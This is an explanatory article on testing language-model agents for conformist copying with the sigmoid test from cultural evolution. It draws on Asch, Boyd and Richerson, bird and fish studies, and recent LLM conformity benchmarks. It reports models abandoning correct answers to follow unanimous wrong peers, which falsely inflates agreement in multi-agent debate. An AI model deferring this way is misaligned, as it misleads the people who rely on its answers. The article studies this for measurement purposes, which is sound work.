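# Using the sigmoid test from cultural evolution to identify conformist copying among language-model agents

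## What conformist copying is and what the sigmoid test infers

Conformist copying is a concept from cultural evolution, the field that models how behaviours and beliefs spread as people and animals learn from one another. A learner is a conformist copier if it adopts the majority's behaviour more often than the size of the majority alone would predict. Researchers usually look for this tendency in the shape of a curve, and they can draw the same curve for language models that read each other's answers.

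Suppose five language-model agents answer a question separately. Four answer A and the fifth answers B. Each agent then reads the other four answers and answers again, and the fifth agent changes to A. The switch alone doesn't show that the agent conformed, though most people would say it did. A model that gets the same question twice sometimes changes its answer even when it hasn't seen any other agent's answer. The agent may also have found a good argument for A in its peers' text, or taken four matching answers as decent evidence, which they often are. Or it may have chosen A simply because the rest of the group had.

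Even if the peers did cause the switch, we can't tell from a unanimous group whether the agent is specially drawn to majorities or copies anybody at all. An agent that copied one of its four peers at random would also have said A every time, because all four said A. Distinguishing the two requires peers that disagree with each other.

### Peer share, response curve and copying line

An answer's *peer share* for a learner is the fraction holding that answer among the other agents whose answers the learner sees. In the example, A has a peer share of 1 for the fifth agent and 3/4 for each of the other four.

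An experimenter can repeat the exercise many times with different splits among the peers, then plot how often the learner gives an answer against that answer's peer share. This plot is the *response curve*, which biologists call an acquisition curve. The natural comparison is the *copying line*, the diagonal where the two quantities are equal. An agent that copies one peer at random falls exactly on this line. For example, if three peers answer A and one answers B, the agent answers A in 75% of trials.

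Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, call copying unbiased when a learner's chance of acquiring a behaviour equals the share of the previous generation that shows it. If 73% show the behaviour, an unbiased learner has a 73% chance of acquiring it, and a conformist learner has a higher chance. The distinction matters to anthropologists because unbiased copying cannot keep neighbouring groups different. If 5% of each group's members take their beliefs from the other group, each group moves 5% of the way toward the other, and the difference between them shrinks by a tenth every generation. Conformist copying can maintain the difference by pulling each group toward its own majority.

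By the usual definition, given in Hong's *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, a learner has a *conformist bias* if it adopts the most common variant with a probability higher than that variant's actual frequency. The 73% learner above has no such bias, even though it sides with the majority nearly three times out of four. For the same reason, a claim that a model "follows the majority 80% of the time" can't be interpreted without knowing how large the majorities were.

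### Giving way to a unanimous group

Psychologists often use the word conformity differently, to mean giving up one's own judgement under pressure from a group. The standard case is Solomon Asch's line experiment, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one student in each group were working with the experimenter, and these others unanimously named a wrong line on 12 of 18 trials. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students Asch tested accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices on those 12 trials.

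The figure more often quoted is about 32%, from Asch's first report in 1951. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that one ally who gave the correct answer cut it to about 5.5%. Asch's 1955 article reports a smaller effect, with subjects who had a partner making a quarter as many errors as those who faced a unanimous majority. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, replicated the basic result in Bern, using the line task with five confederates. They found 33% errors, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers.

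None of this is evidence of a conformist bias as cultural evolution defines it. When the group is unanimous, the wrong answer has a peer share of 1, and a random copier would always adopt it. Asch's subjects adopted it about a third of the time, far below the copying line. When one of the seven others is an ally, the wrong answer still has a peer share of 6/7, or 86%, but subjects adopted it only 5.5% of the time. They could judge the lengths of the lines for themselves and mostly believed what they saw. The copying line describes a learner whose only information comes from its peers, which is not what Asch set out to study.

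Asch also varied the size of the group. The error rate was 3.6% with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, then stayed between roughly 31% and 37% for groups of up to fifteen. The opponents were always unanimous, so the peer share was 1 throughout. Because the horizontal axis of the response curve measures the fraction of peers rather than their number, an experiment that varies only the number of unanimous opponents yields a single point on that axis.

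Recent work on language models has the same ambiguity. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all agreed on the same wrong option. When nobody had a group label, the models switched from the answer they had given alone to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. They call this rate conformity, which fits Asch's tradition. The rate measures how often a model yields to a unanimous group, but it doesn't show whether the model would fall above or below the copying line when peers are split.

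Asch also interviewed his subjects, and their reasons varied. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right." Others went along so as "not to spoil your results," but the recorded behaviour was identical. *Deference* here refers to the second kind of motive and its analogue in a machine. It means adopting an answer because the group holds it, beyond what the answer's value as evidence, the arguments given for it or the mere repetition of its text would produce. Deference is thus a possible cause of the adoption rates that a conformist bias describes.

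### Boyd and Richerson's rule

The mathematics of conformist copying goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. *Model 5*, a chapter of Mesoudi's tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, derives their rule from a small table. A fraction p of the population shows behaviour A, and the rest show behaviour B. Each new learner meets three individuals at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. A parameter D, from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the conformist bias.

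| Peers showing A | Chance of meeting such a trio | Probability of adopting A | The same with D = 1 | Chance of such a trio when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 | 1 | 0.432 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 | 0 | 0.288 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 | 0 | 0.064 |

With D = 0 the adoption probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is copying one of the three at random. A positive D adds a bonus when A has two of the three and takes away the same amount when A has only one. To find the fraction p′ of the next generation that shows A, multiply the second column by the third and add up the rows. The terms without D sum to p. The terms with D sum to p²(1 − p) − p(1 − p)², which factorises, and the result is

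p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

At D = 1 the learner always takes the majority of its three peers. If 60% of the population shows A, a learner meets three A's with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. It adopts A in both cases, so p′ = 0.648. The formula gives the same value: 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.648. Henrich and Boyd illustrate conformist transmission with a behaviour that goes from 60% to "say, 65%" in a generation, which is almost exactly what the rule gives at D = 1.

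The added term is zero at p = 0, p = 1/2 and p = 1, negative between 0 and 1/2, and positive between 1/2 and 1. The plot of p′ against p therefore starts at the origin, runs below the copying line, crosses it at p = 1/2, runs above it and meets it again at p = 1. The test is named for this S-shape, or sigmoid. The S is rather shallow, so detecting the three-peer rule from population frequencies means detecting a modest bend. Even with D = 1, the curve departs from the line by at most about 9.6 percentage points, at frequencies near 21% and 79%.

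### An individual's strategy and a population's outcome

The horizontal axis of that S is the frequency of A in the whole population, but each learner sees only three individuals. At D = 1, its strategy is to adopt A if two or three of them show it, and otherwise to adopt B. Plotted against the share of A among those three, this strategy is a step. The smooth curve appears only after averaging over all the trios that learners might meet.

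The two plots can differ a great deal for the same agent. A majority-of-three learner that sees two A's and one B always adopts A, which is 33 points above the copying line. If it instead meets three random members of a population where two thirds show A, it adopts A about 74% of the time, only 7 points above the line. An experimenter who writes the peers' answers knows what the learner saw and can plot the strategy, while a field biologist who knows only how common each behaviour is in the flock plots the outcome. Experiments on language models can produce either plot, depending on whether the horizontal axis records the peers' answers in the agent's prompt or how common each answer is in the larger group from which the program drew those peers.

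If every learner follows the rule above with a positive D, the response curve must be sigmoid. In the *sigmoid test*, the researcher reasons in reverse, observing an S-shaped response curve and inferring that the individuals have a conformist bias. This inference is sound only if nothing else plausible produces the same shape, but other causes, such as a shared preference for one answer or a habit of copying a few influential members, can produce it too. Researchers dispute how often this happens in practice. The researcher must also first decide from finite data whether the curve is S-shaped at all, and the answer depends on how one fits the curve.

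The response curve is different from the more familiar S-shaped diffusion curve, which plots the fraction of people who have adopted something, such as a new crop or gadget, against time. That fraction often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Henrich (2001) used the dynamics of such adoption to argue that biased cultural transmission, more than individual trial and error, drives changes in behaviour. But biased transmission includes more than conformity, and an S over time is poor evidence for conformity in particular. A behaviour that people readily copy for its own merits will produce one even if nobody in the population is a conformist. Conformist copying on its own makes a new behaviour rarer. Under Boyd and Richerson's rule with D = 1, a behaviour held by 10% of the population drops to 2.8% in the next generation. A chart of how many agents hold answer A after each round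 of a discussion is also a diffusion curve, so little can be inferred from its shape about how any one agent responds to its peers.

### Debate, voting and the worth of agreement

Programs combine the answers of language-model agents mainly in two ways. In a plain vote, several models, or several runs of one model, answer a question without seeing each other's answers, and the program returns the most common answer. In *multi-agent debate*, each agent first answers alone. The program then pastes the other agents' answers, often with their reasoning, into each agent's next prompt and asks again. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until all the agents agree, then chooses the final answer, usually by a vote. Because an agent sees its peers' answers only as text, an experimenter can replace the peers with *scripted peers*, which are answers written in advance, and control what share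 of them give each answer.

People who build such systems tend to treat agreement as a sign of correctness, but how strong a sign it is depends on what produced it. Suppose the question put to the five agents has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and each agent is right 70% of the time, with errors independent of the others'. Each independent answer for A then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7/3, and each answer for B divides them by 7/3. Five independent answers for A would give odds of about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. But the first round produced four answers for A and one for B, which gives odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%.

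If the fifth agent then switched out of deference, the final tally is unanimous, but the evidence is still four against one. The chance of error is about 7%, five times what it would be if all five agents had reached the answer independently. If the agent had instead switched because it found a mistake in its own working, its new answer would add some evidence. In the extreme case, one agent answers and the other four defer to it in a chain, so the five votes are only as reliable as a single agent, which is 70%. Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so figures that assume independence overstate reliability even when no agent defers.

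Asch similarly concluded that consensus in human groups is productive only when each member contributes independently from his own experience and insight. Soffer and colleagues recommend that designers of multi-agent systems collect each agent's judgement before it sees its peers' judgements. In the example, this keeps a record of answer B, which a count of the final votes would have lost.

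## How the test has been run on people and animals

To run the sigmoid test, researchers need to know, for each choice, what share of peers showed the learner each behaviour and what the learner did next. The learner's response is usually easy to record. The share is harder to measure, and experiments on people and animals differ mostly in how researchers obtain it. In a laboratory, they can tell the learner the share, but for birds in a wood they have to reconstruct it from records of which birds were present and when.

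### Telling people the share

Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2008), in *Conformists and mavericks*, ran a laboratory version with 70 students in Zürich. The students chose repeatedly between two "technologies", red and blue. One colour paid about 38 units on average and the other about 30, but payoffs varied so much (a standard deviation of about 12) that a single payoff revealed little about which colour was better. Five students were individual learners, who chose a colour and then saw what it had paid. Another six or seven students never saw any payoffs. Before each choice, they saw only how many of the five had chosen each colour. The experiment ran for six blocks of 25 periods, and the better colour was redrawn at random for each block.

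These social learners had no reason to prefer either colour at the start of a block and could learn about the colours only from the five peers, so the copying line is a fair baseline for them, which it wasn't for Asch's subjects. The peer share could take any value from 0 to 1 in steps of a fifth, so the design allowed for minorities as well as majorities.

Efferson and colleagues point out that a researcher can't establish conformity just by showing that larger majorities attract more followers. Suppose a learner picks a colour 55% of the time when 60% of its peers hold it, and 65% of the time when 80% do. It follows the larger majority more often, but in both cases its chance of picking the colour is lower than the share of peers who hold it, so a group of such learners would drift back toward an even split. When Efferson and colleagues plotted Asch's group-size data, every point fell outside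 the region consistent with conformity, though they don't take this as evidence of anti-conformity.

In the Zürich experiment, some of the social learners behaved as Boyd and Richerson's conformist rule predicts. The rest, the mavericks of the title, did not respond to the shares. The average of such a mixed group can be misleading. If half the players always take the majority colour and the other half toss a coin, the majority colour gets 75% of the choices whatever its share. This average is above the copying line at a share of 3/5 and below it at 4/5, although no individual player's curve crosses the line between those shares.

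Even a steep individual curve would not show deference here. The five individual learners had tried the colours, so their majority was evidence about which one paid more. A player who cared only about money therefore had good reason to follow it every time. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues note in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space* that conformity helps learners when the people they copy face the same task, but harms them when the task is different. A learner's beliefs about the people being copied can therefore change the curve.

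Other laboratory studies gave people more information. McElreath and colleagues had used a similar choice between noisy payoffs in 2005. In *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008) let participants see what other people had earned as well as what they had chosen, and most participants seemed to use both. Morgan and colleagues (2012) tested people on several computer tasks and found that how much they relied on demonstrators depended on the demonstrators' agreement, the difficulty of the task and the person's own confidence. The peer share is therefore only one of the factors that affect the curve in these studies.

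Stating the share may also suggest to players the behaviour that the experimenter is looking for. A screen that shows only "three red, two blue" more or less prompts the player to use those numbers. The player also gets exact numbers without effort, while outside the laboratory people have to watch others, remember what they did and keep some sort of tally. These experiments show what people do with a share they know, but not how often they would bother to work one out.

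### Cards at a zoo

In 2012 Claidière, Bowler and Whiten tried the test on people outside the laboratory. Visitors to a zoo exhibit could write or draw an answer to a question on a card, and perhaps win a small prize. The experimenters varied the mix of written and drawn cards on display and counted how many new cards contained writing. The display had a strong effect, but the response curve was roughly a straight line, with at most a small conformist bend. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context*, a 2014 follow-up by Claidière, Bowler and colleagues, again found a largely linear response.

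The experimenters knew what was on the board, but not which cards each visitor looked at. If every visitor looked at three cards and followed the majority, the crowd's response curve would still show only the shallow S of Boyd and Richerson's rule. Any visitors who would have drawn a picture whatever they saw would flatten the curve further. The zoo result is therefore good evidence that the population's response was close to linear, but weaker evidence of how an individual would respond to a known share, which the Zürich experiment measured.

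### Sticklebacks at two feeders

Pike and Laland (2010), in *Conformist learning in nine-spined sticklebacks' foraging decisions*, used live demonstrators to vary the share of fish at each of two feeders. A test fish first learned from its own experience that one feeder gave more food. It then watched six other fish feed at the same feeders, with the rich and poor feeders swapped. The six split 3–3, 2–4 or 1–5 between the poor feeder and the rich one. The experimenters then removed the demonstrators and recorded, every six seconds for a minute and a half, which feeder the test fish was near. Each condition had 15 to 17 fish.

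The fish spent more time at the feeder shown to be rich when more demonstrators had fed there. Pike and Laland scored this as the number of observations near that feeder minus the number near the other. The average score rose by 0.47 when the number of demonstrators at the rich feeder went from three to four, and by 2.66, about 5.7 times as much, when it went from four to five. They took this disproportionate increase as the mark of conformity. They also ran controls with the same splits of fish but no food. Fish copied less in every control, so a preference for large shoals can't explain the whole effect.

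The experiment is limited as a sigmoid test, though. It covers only three peer shares, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, with none below 1/2. The main analysis compares averages rather than fitting an S-curve. The scale measures time spent near a feeder, not the probability of adopting it, so there is no copying line to compare the results with. A conformist curve also should not accelerate over this range, because an S-curve is steepest in the middle. Under Boyd and Richerson's rule at full strength, adoption rises from 50% to 74% to 93% at these three shares, so the second increase is smaller than the first.

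However, each fish had already learned to favour the other feeder. Such a *prior preference*, a leaning toward one option independent of what its peers do, shifts the response curve sideways, so the steep part of the S could fall between 2/3 and 5/6. But three data points are too few to estimate both the shift and the shape.

Heyes and Pearce offered a simpler explanation, that the fish paid attention to heightened feeding activity. Fish at the rich feeder had six feeding bouts per session, and fish at the poor feeder had two. If every fish fed in every bout, the ratio of feeding at the rich feeder to the poor one was 3 to 1 with an even split, 6 to 1 with four fish against two, and 15 to 1 with five against one. A fish drawn to the busier feeder in proportion to that ratio would show an accelerating response even if it were insensitive to the number of demonstrators. The foodless controls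 don't exclude this explanation, because removing the food also removed the feeding. The explanation is plausible for this species, since Pike, Kendal and colleagues (2010) found in *Learning by proportional observation in a species of fish* that sticklebacks copied a demonstrator's choice of patch with a probability proportional to its payoff.

### Great tits and a sliding door

The main field study took place in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where most great tits wear electronic leg tags. Aplin, Farine and colleagues (2015), in *Experimentally induced innovations lead to persistent culture via conformity in wild birds*, caught two males from each of eight sub-populations. In five sub-populations, they trained both males to open a puzzle box by sliding its door, to the left in some sub-populations and to the right in others. The males from the other three got no training. The researchers then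 released the birds, put out boxes that gave a live mealworm whichever way the door was slid, and logged every visit over 20 days.

The trained technique spread to an average of 75% of the birds, and 414 birds solved the box a total of 57,909 times. Each sub-population strongly favoured the direction that its two trained birds had introduced. This shows social learning but not conformity, since birds that copied one another at random would also start with the first demonstrators' technique. The bias then grew by an estimated 14% a day. Random copying would not be expected to produce this trend, though birds settling into their own habits might.

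Aplin and colleagues compared each bird's first recorded solution with what it could have seen just before. They counted all the solutions in the bird's group at that site in the preceding 245 seconds, the average length of a flock's visit to ordinary feeders nearby. A sigmoid fitted the resulting response curve much better than a straight line, by 38.34 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. They also fitted S-curves to the growing number of solvers over time, but those are diffusion curves, which don't test for conformity.

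The S-shaped curve is well supported as a description of the data, but it is less certain what each bird saw. A bird may have watched others five minutes earlier, outside the time window, or faced the other way during it. Each point on the published plot represents between one and 147 birds. Since every site had a strong local tradition, most birds probably learned in nearly unanimous groups, and fewer in the evenly divided ones, where a conformist and a random copier differ most.

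Researchers also disagreed about whether to count solutions or birds. Suppose that during the window one bird slides the door left eight times and two others each slide it right once. Left then accounts for 80% of the solutions but only 33% of the birds. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argued that conformity concerns the number of individuals, so repeated solutions by one bird should count once. A reanalysis in *Counting conformity* (Aplin, Farine and colleagues, 2015) found that both methods gave similar results. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, treat that finding as settling the matter for most practical cases. Two of the three had worked on the original experiment. The paper also responds to a separate objection, based on simulations, that pooled data can produce an S-shaped curve without any conformists.

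### Birds that already know an answer

Of 14 great tits that moved during the study to a site with the opposite tradition, 10 switched to the local technique. Van Leeuwen and Haun (2014) suggest that animals in such studies may simply prefer social information to their own, however many demonstrators there are, even though the switching looks like conformity in the everyday sense.

Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2024), in *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs*, tested the switch directly with 144 wild-caught great tits in 18 aviary groups. Once a technique had spread through each group, they swapped birds between groups with opposite traditions. When both techniques gave the same food, immigrants used the residents' technique for only 21% to 27% of their solutions on average. When the residents' technique gave better food, the average was 84% to 89%. Chimento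 and colleagues write that tits that already know the puzzle "do not appear to conform for the sake of conformity". This weakens the evidence from the 14 wild migrants, but it doesn't affect the curve for first solutions, because that curve describes birds with no technique of their own.

Age also seems to affect conformity. Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, offered almonds dyed red or blue to wild sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney, and 349 birds at five roosts learned to eat them. The researchers modelled each choice as a mixture of the bird's own experience and the choices other birds had made in the last 60 seconds. In *Bugs and features*, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2017) wrote that the great tit study was the only one they knew of that claimed conformity and had used such a time window.

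If other birds have recently taken *R* red almonds and *B* blue ones, the social part of the model gives red a probability of

R^f / (R^f + B^f).

When f = 1, this is the copying line, and when f is above 1, it is an S-shaped curve. The last column below shows what each estimate implies when three of the last four almonds taken were red.

| Cockatoos | Mean estimate of f | Probability that f is above 1 | Social pull toward red at a share of 75% |
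|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile females | 1.67 | 0.86 | 86% |
| Juvenile males | 1.95 | 0.92 | 89% |
| Adult females | 1.14 | 0.61 | 78% |
| Adult males | 0.89 | 0.43 | 73% |

The juveniles look conformist and the adults don't, but the evidence is moderate. Only 37 juveniles were of known sex, and neither juvenile estimate excludes f = 1 with 95% confidence. Social information also had little influence on each choice. Its weight in related models of the same data was between 0.08 and 0.19, with the bird's own experience making up the rest. The cockatoos also preferred red. Demonstrators trained on blue switched to red on the first day, and the model had no term for this preference. Penndorf and colleagues expect the omission to distort the weight on social information more than f.

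An experiment on zebra finches, closer in design to the laboratory one, gave a negative result. In *Conformity and individual preference shape nest material use in zebra finches*, Self, Camacho-Alpízar and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of 75 males preferred blue or yellow string. Each male then spent about two and a half days in view of four nests, zero to four of which were in the colour he liked less. A higher share of nests in that colour made him more likely to touch it first when he came to build, but had no reliable overall effect on the material he used in his nest. Males with weak preferences may have followed the majority more (p = 0.051).

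Self and colleagues found no sign of conformist transmission, but with 15 males at each peer share, they could have detected only strong conformity. At a peer share of 3/4, a proportion estimated from 15 random copiers has a standard error of 11 percentage points. An earlier feeding experiment, *Foraging zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata) are public information users rather than conformists*, also provided evidence against conformity in this species.

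The newer experiments make it harder to describe a whole species as conformist. The clearest S-curves come from learners with little experience of their own, such as great tits facing the puzzle for the first time.

### How a language-model prompt compares

A prompt that lists four peers' answers is much closer to the Zürich screen than to Wytham Woods. The experimenter knows which answers the prompt contained, and doesn't have to choose a time window or guess which way anyone was facing. With scripted peers, the experimenter can cover every share, including the shares below one half that were missing from the stickleback study, and repeat each one hundreds of times. The prompt has the same weakness as the screen, because if it contains little besides a tally of answers, it may suggest that the tally should determine the answer.

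The Zürich students had no initial view about red and blue, but a language model asked a factual question usually favours some answer before any peers' answers appear in its prompt. Like the trained sticklebacks or the finches with a favourite string, it may therefore have a response curve that is off-centre from the start. In a long debate, one agent can post the same answer five times, so the experimenter also has to decide whether to count agents or messages, just as the great tit researchers had to choose between counting birds and counting solutions.

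## Measuring a language model's response to its peers

To draw a response curve for a language model, an experimenter needs many prompts that differ only in how the peers' answers are split. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a question with a fixed set of possible answers, preferably two.
2. Ask it several times with no peers in the prompt, and note how often the model gives each answer.
3. Write the peers' answers, deciding at random which answer gets the larger share and which peers give it.
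4. Vary the peer share over its whole range, from 0 to 1.
5. Query the model repeatedly at each share, in a new conversation each time.
6. Record which answer the model gives, and not only whether it changed.

Most of these steps involve a choice that can shift or bend the curve.

### The question and the no-peer answer

An agent's responses are easiest to interpret when the question has no right answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, showed agents a list of random names, each followed by the letter "k" or "z", and asked which "opinion" the agent wanted to support. Nothing favours either letter, so the copying line is a fair baseline.

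Even then, the labels matter. When De Marzo and colleagues called the options "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". Swapping the two labels at random between queries cancels a weak preference, but this one was too strong to cancel. The averaged curve no longer rose steadily, and it didn't reach 1 even when every peer agreed. A model that always says "yes" will choose each option half the time after the swap, so its response curve will be a flat line at 1/2.

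Real questions are closer to what agents do in a debate, but the model usually brings a prior preference to them. If there are more than two options, the peer share also doesn't fully describe how the peers split. In one condition of *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), three of six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer's peer share was 1/2, which would be a tie if there were only two options, but here it led each wrong answer by three votes to one.

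Most studies ask for the no-peer answer only once, which doesn't separate knowledge from luck. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models and estimated that lucky guesses made up roughly 12% of the correct answers on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model is likely to change a guess easily, so guesses inflate the apparent effect of peers. It is better to treat the no-peer answer as a probability, which the experimenter can estimate by sampling repeatedly or read from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, as Hu and Qu (2026) did in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*.

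Many studies, including the one by Soffer and colleagues, also discard the questions that a model gets wrong when it answers alone. This makes sense if the aim is to count the correct answers that the model gives up because of its peers. But the peers' wrong answer is then always one that the model didn't choose alone, so the model's prior preference works against it on every trial. To measure a response curve, the experimenter should have each share of peers give answers the model favours on some trials and answers it doesn't favour on others.

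### Writing the peers

The alternative to scripted peers is a live group. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had 32 agents exchange messages for eight rounds and estimated how the agents respond to one another from the changes of opinion that followed. This method captures how an actual group behaves, but the experimenters don't control what share of a learner's peers hold each answer. The peers and the learner may therefore reach the same answer because the question is easy, without influencing one another.

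Scripted peers remove this problem because the experimenter assigns the shares. Soffer and colleagues argue that a model can't tell scripted answers from live ones, but they acknowledge that scripted peers never react. A scripted experiment therefore measures one step of a debate and can't show how the debate would develop.

The experimenter should shuffle the order of the peers for each query. Suppose a model always copies the last peer in the list. If the dissenters always come last, a single dissenter makes the model disagree with the majority, and its curve looks strongly anti-conformist. When the order is random, the last peer is a random peer, so the same model falls exactly on the copying line. Soffer and colleagues always placed their one correct ally fourth of seven. Hu and Qu used three orderings and checked whether the order mattered.

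Showing a model its own earlier answer can make it less likely to change that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, in most conditions with advice from a fictitious second model. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the second prompt displayed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced that answer. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and there was no advice against it.

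An agent's own earlier answer, when visible, therefore acts rather like an extra, heavily weighted vote for that answer. The experimenter should show it to learn how agents behave in a debate, where they normally see their earlier answers, and hide it to isolate the response to peers. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) instead writes an "initial preference" into the prompt, which the experimenter can assign at random, like the peers' answers.

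**Memory.** Starting a new conversation for each query keeps earlier trials out of the prompt. Otherwise the model may respond to its own record of agreeing, or to which peers turned out to be reliable. Those effects are reasonable to study, but they require a separate experiment.

Hu and Qu tested whether models respond to the number of speakers or the number of messages. They showed models one, two, three or six messages, which either repeated the same line or came from differently named speakers with one line each. They found that repeating one wrong answer can be more persuasive than adding speakers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) similarly found that every model tested leaned toward information that a single source had repeated. In a scripted test, each peer should therefore get one line of about the same length. In a transcript of a real debate, the analyst should compute both the share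 of agents and the share of messages supporting each answer.

A tally avoids the problems of order and repetition. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) gives the peer share as a percentage, along with the agent's previous answer. Its example prompt has 75% of "your 10 peers" answering the opposite, which would be 7.5 peers. A whole-number count avoids such splits and makes the group size explicit.

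### Why unanimous peers give a rate and no curve

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) ran an experiment of the more common kind in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. They tested 11 models on BenchForm, their benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly on reasoning. Each model first answered alone. In the "Wrong Guidance" condition, it answered again after six scripted peers had all given a wrong answer. The conformity rate is the fraction of questions that the model got right alone but wrong after seeing the peers' answers. It was 14.7% for Llama3-70B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 95.3% for Qwen2-7B.

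These rates are useful for comparing how easily the models give way to their peers. But like Asch's error rates, each gives only one point on the response curve, at a peer share of 1, where even Qwen2-7B falls below the copying line. A straight line, an S-shaped curve and a step could all pass through that point. The rates also count every wrong answer, including those the peers didn't give. Soffer and colleagues count only switches to the majority's answer, which is closer to what a response curve plots.

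Weng and colleagues also reduced the majority from six peers to three, or from all of the peers to half of them, while keeping six peers in the prompt to hold its length constant. Llama3-70B's conformity rate dropped from 69.9% to 32.6%. These results come from the "Doubt" condition, in which the peers give wrong answers in several earlier rounds and the correct answer in the last one. The conformity rate still counts correct answers that turned wrong, so the 69.9% measures how often Llama3-70B went against six unanimous peers, presumably because of their poor record. The two rates therefore can't be read as part of a response curve for copying the majority.

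The dissenters also had a different history from the majority, having been right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. Reducing the majority therefore changed the peers' track records along with the peer share, and the experiment can't show which of the two affected the model. The pattern also didn't hold for every model. Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers dissented. Weng and colleagues describe their setup as a necessary but not sufficient test for conformity. Turning it into a sigmoid test would require dropping the earlier rounds, shuffling the peers and running all seven splits from 0–6 to 6–0.

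### Peer share and the number of peers

Even a full range of shares may not be enough, because the same share can come from groups of different sizes. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, one wrong peer overturned 11.2% of a model's correct MMLU answers on average. A wrong majority with one correct dissenter overturned 15.3%, and four unanimous wrong peers overturned 22.8%. The divided majority had more effect than the lone peer, even though the lone peer represents a share of 1 and the majority a smaller share, so the number of peers evidently matters too. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that going from five other participants to ten often made no significant difference.

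The most complete measurement of both quantities is by Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They used mistral:7b, a small open-weight model, and told it to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. In each prompt, they showed it a one-sentence political post, told it that m of the k accounts the user followed supported the post, and asked it to answer YES or NO to resharing it. They write f(m, k) for the probability of a YES. Of the four posts, two were about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun rights.

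For each post, Baumann and Starnini tested 147 group sizes between k = 1 and k = 155 and queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, making about two million queries per post. The model had no memory of earlier queries, so the prompts could differ only in the post and the two numbers.

If only the peer share mattered, the curves for all group sizes would coincide. They were far apart. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A rule based only on the number of sharers fails as well, as the point where the model becomes more likely than not to share makes clear:

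| Accounts followed (k) | Peer share at which f reaches 1/2, across the four posts | The same as a number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.28–0.34 | about 6–7 |
| 50 | 0.18–0.29 | about 9–15 |
| 152 | 0.08–0.12 | about 12–18 |

As the group grows, the required share falls while the required number rises. De Marzo and colleagues also found that the majority force, a measure of the curve's steepness, was weaker in larger groups for most models in their k-and-z task.

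Each response curve therefore applies to only one group size. The experimenter should fix k, vary m from 0 to k, and then repeat this at other group sizes. Groups of 5, 10 and 20 work well because they all allow shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenter can then measure the effect of group size at a fixed share and the effect of share at a fixed group size. A study of debate among five agents needs only k = 4, because each agent has four peers, and this gives five possible splits.

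Baumann and Starnini also tested whether the measured f(m, k) predicts how far posts spread. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, querying a model for each decision, and the spread closely matched the predictions. Predictions from a curve averaged over group sizes were often badly wrong, in one case by about half of all the agents.

The specific numbers may not carry over to debates. They come from one small model and one prompt, and the choice was asymmetric, because sharing a post is an action and not sharing it is the default. Contacts who haven't shared a post haven't argued against it, so 50 sharers out of 100 is not an even split between rival answers, and there is no particular reason to expect the curve to cross the copying line at 1/2. The instruction to maximise engagement also makes the absolute number of supporters relevant to the choice. In a vote between answers A and B,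 the effect of group size could be smaller or reversed. It has to be measured, because a model may respond differently to a 60% majority in a group of 5 than in a group of 100.

### How many responses are enough

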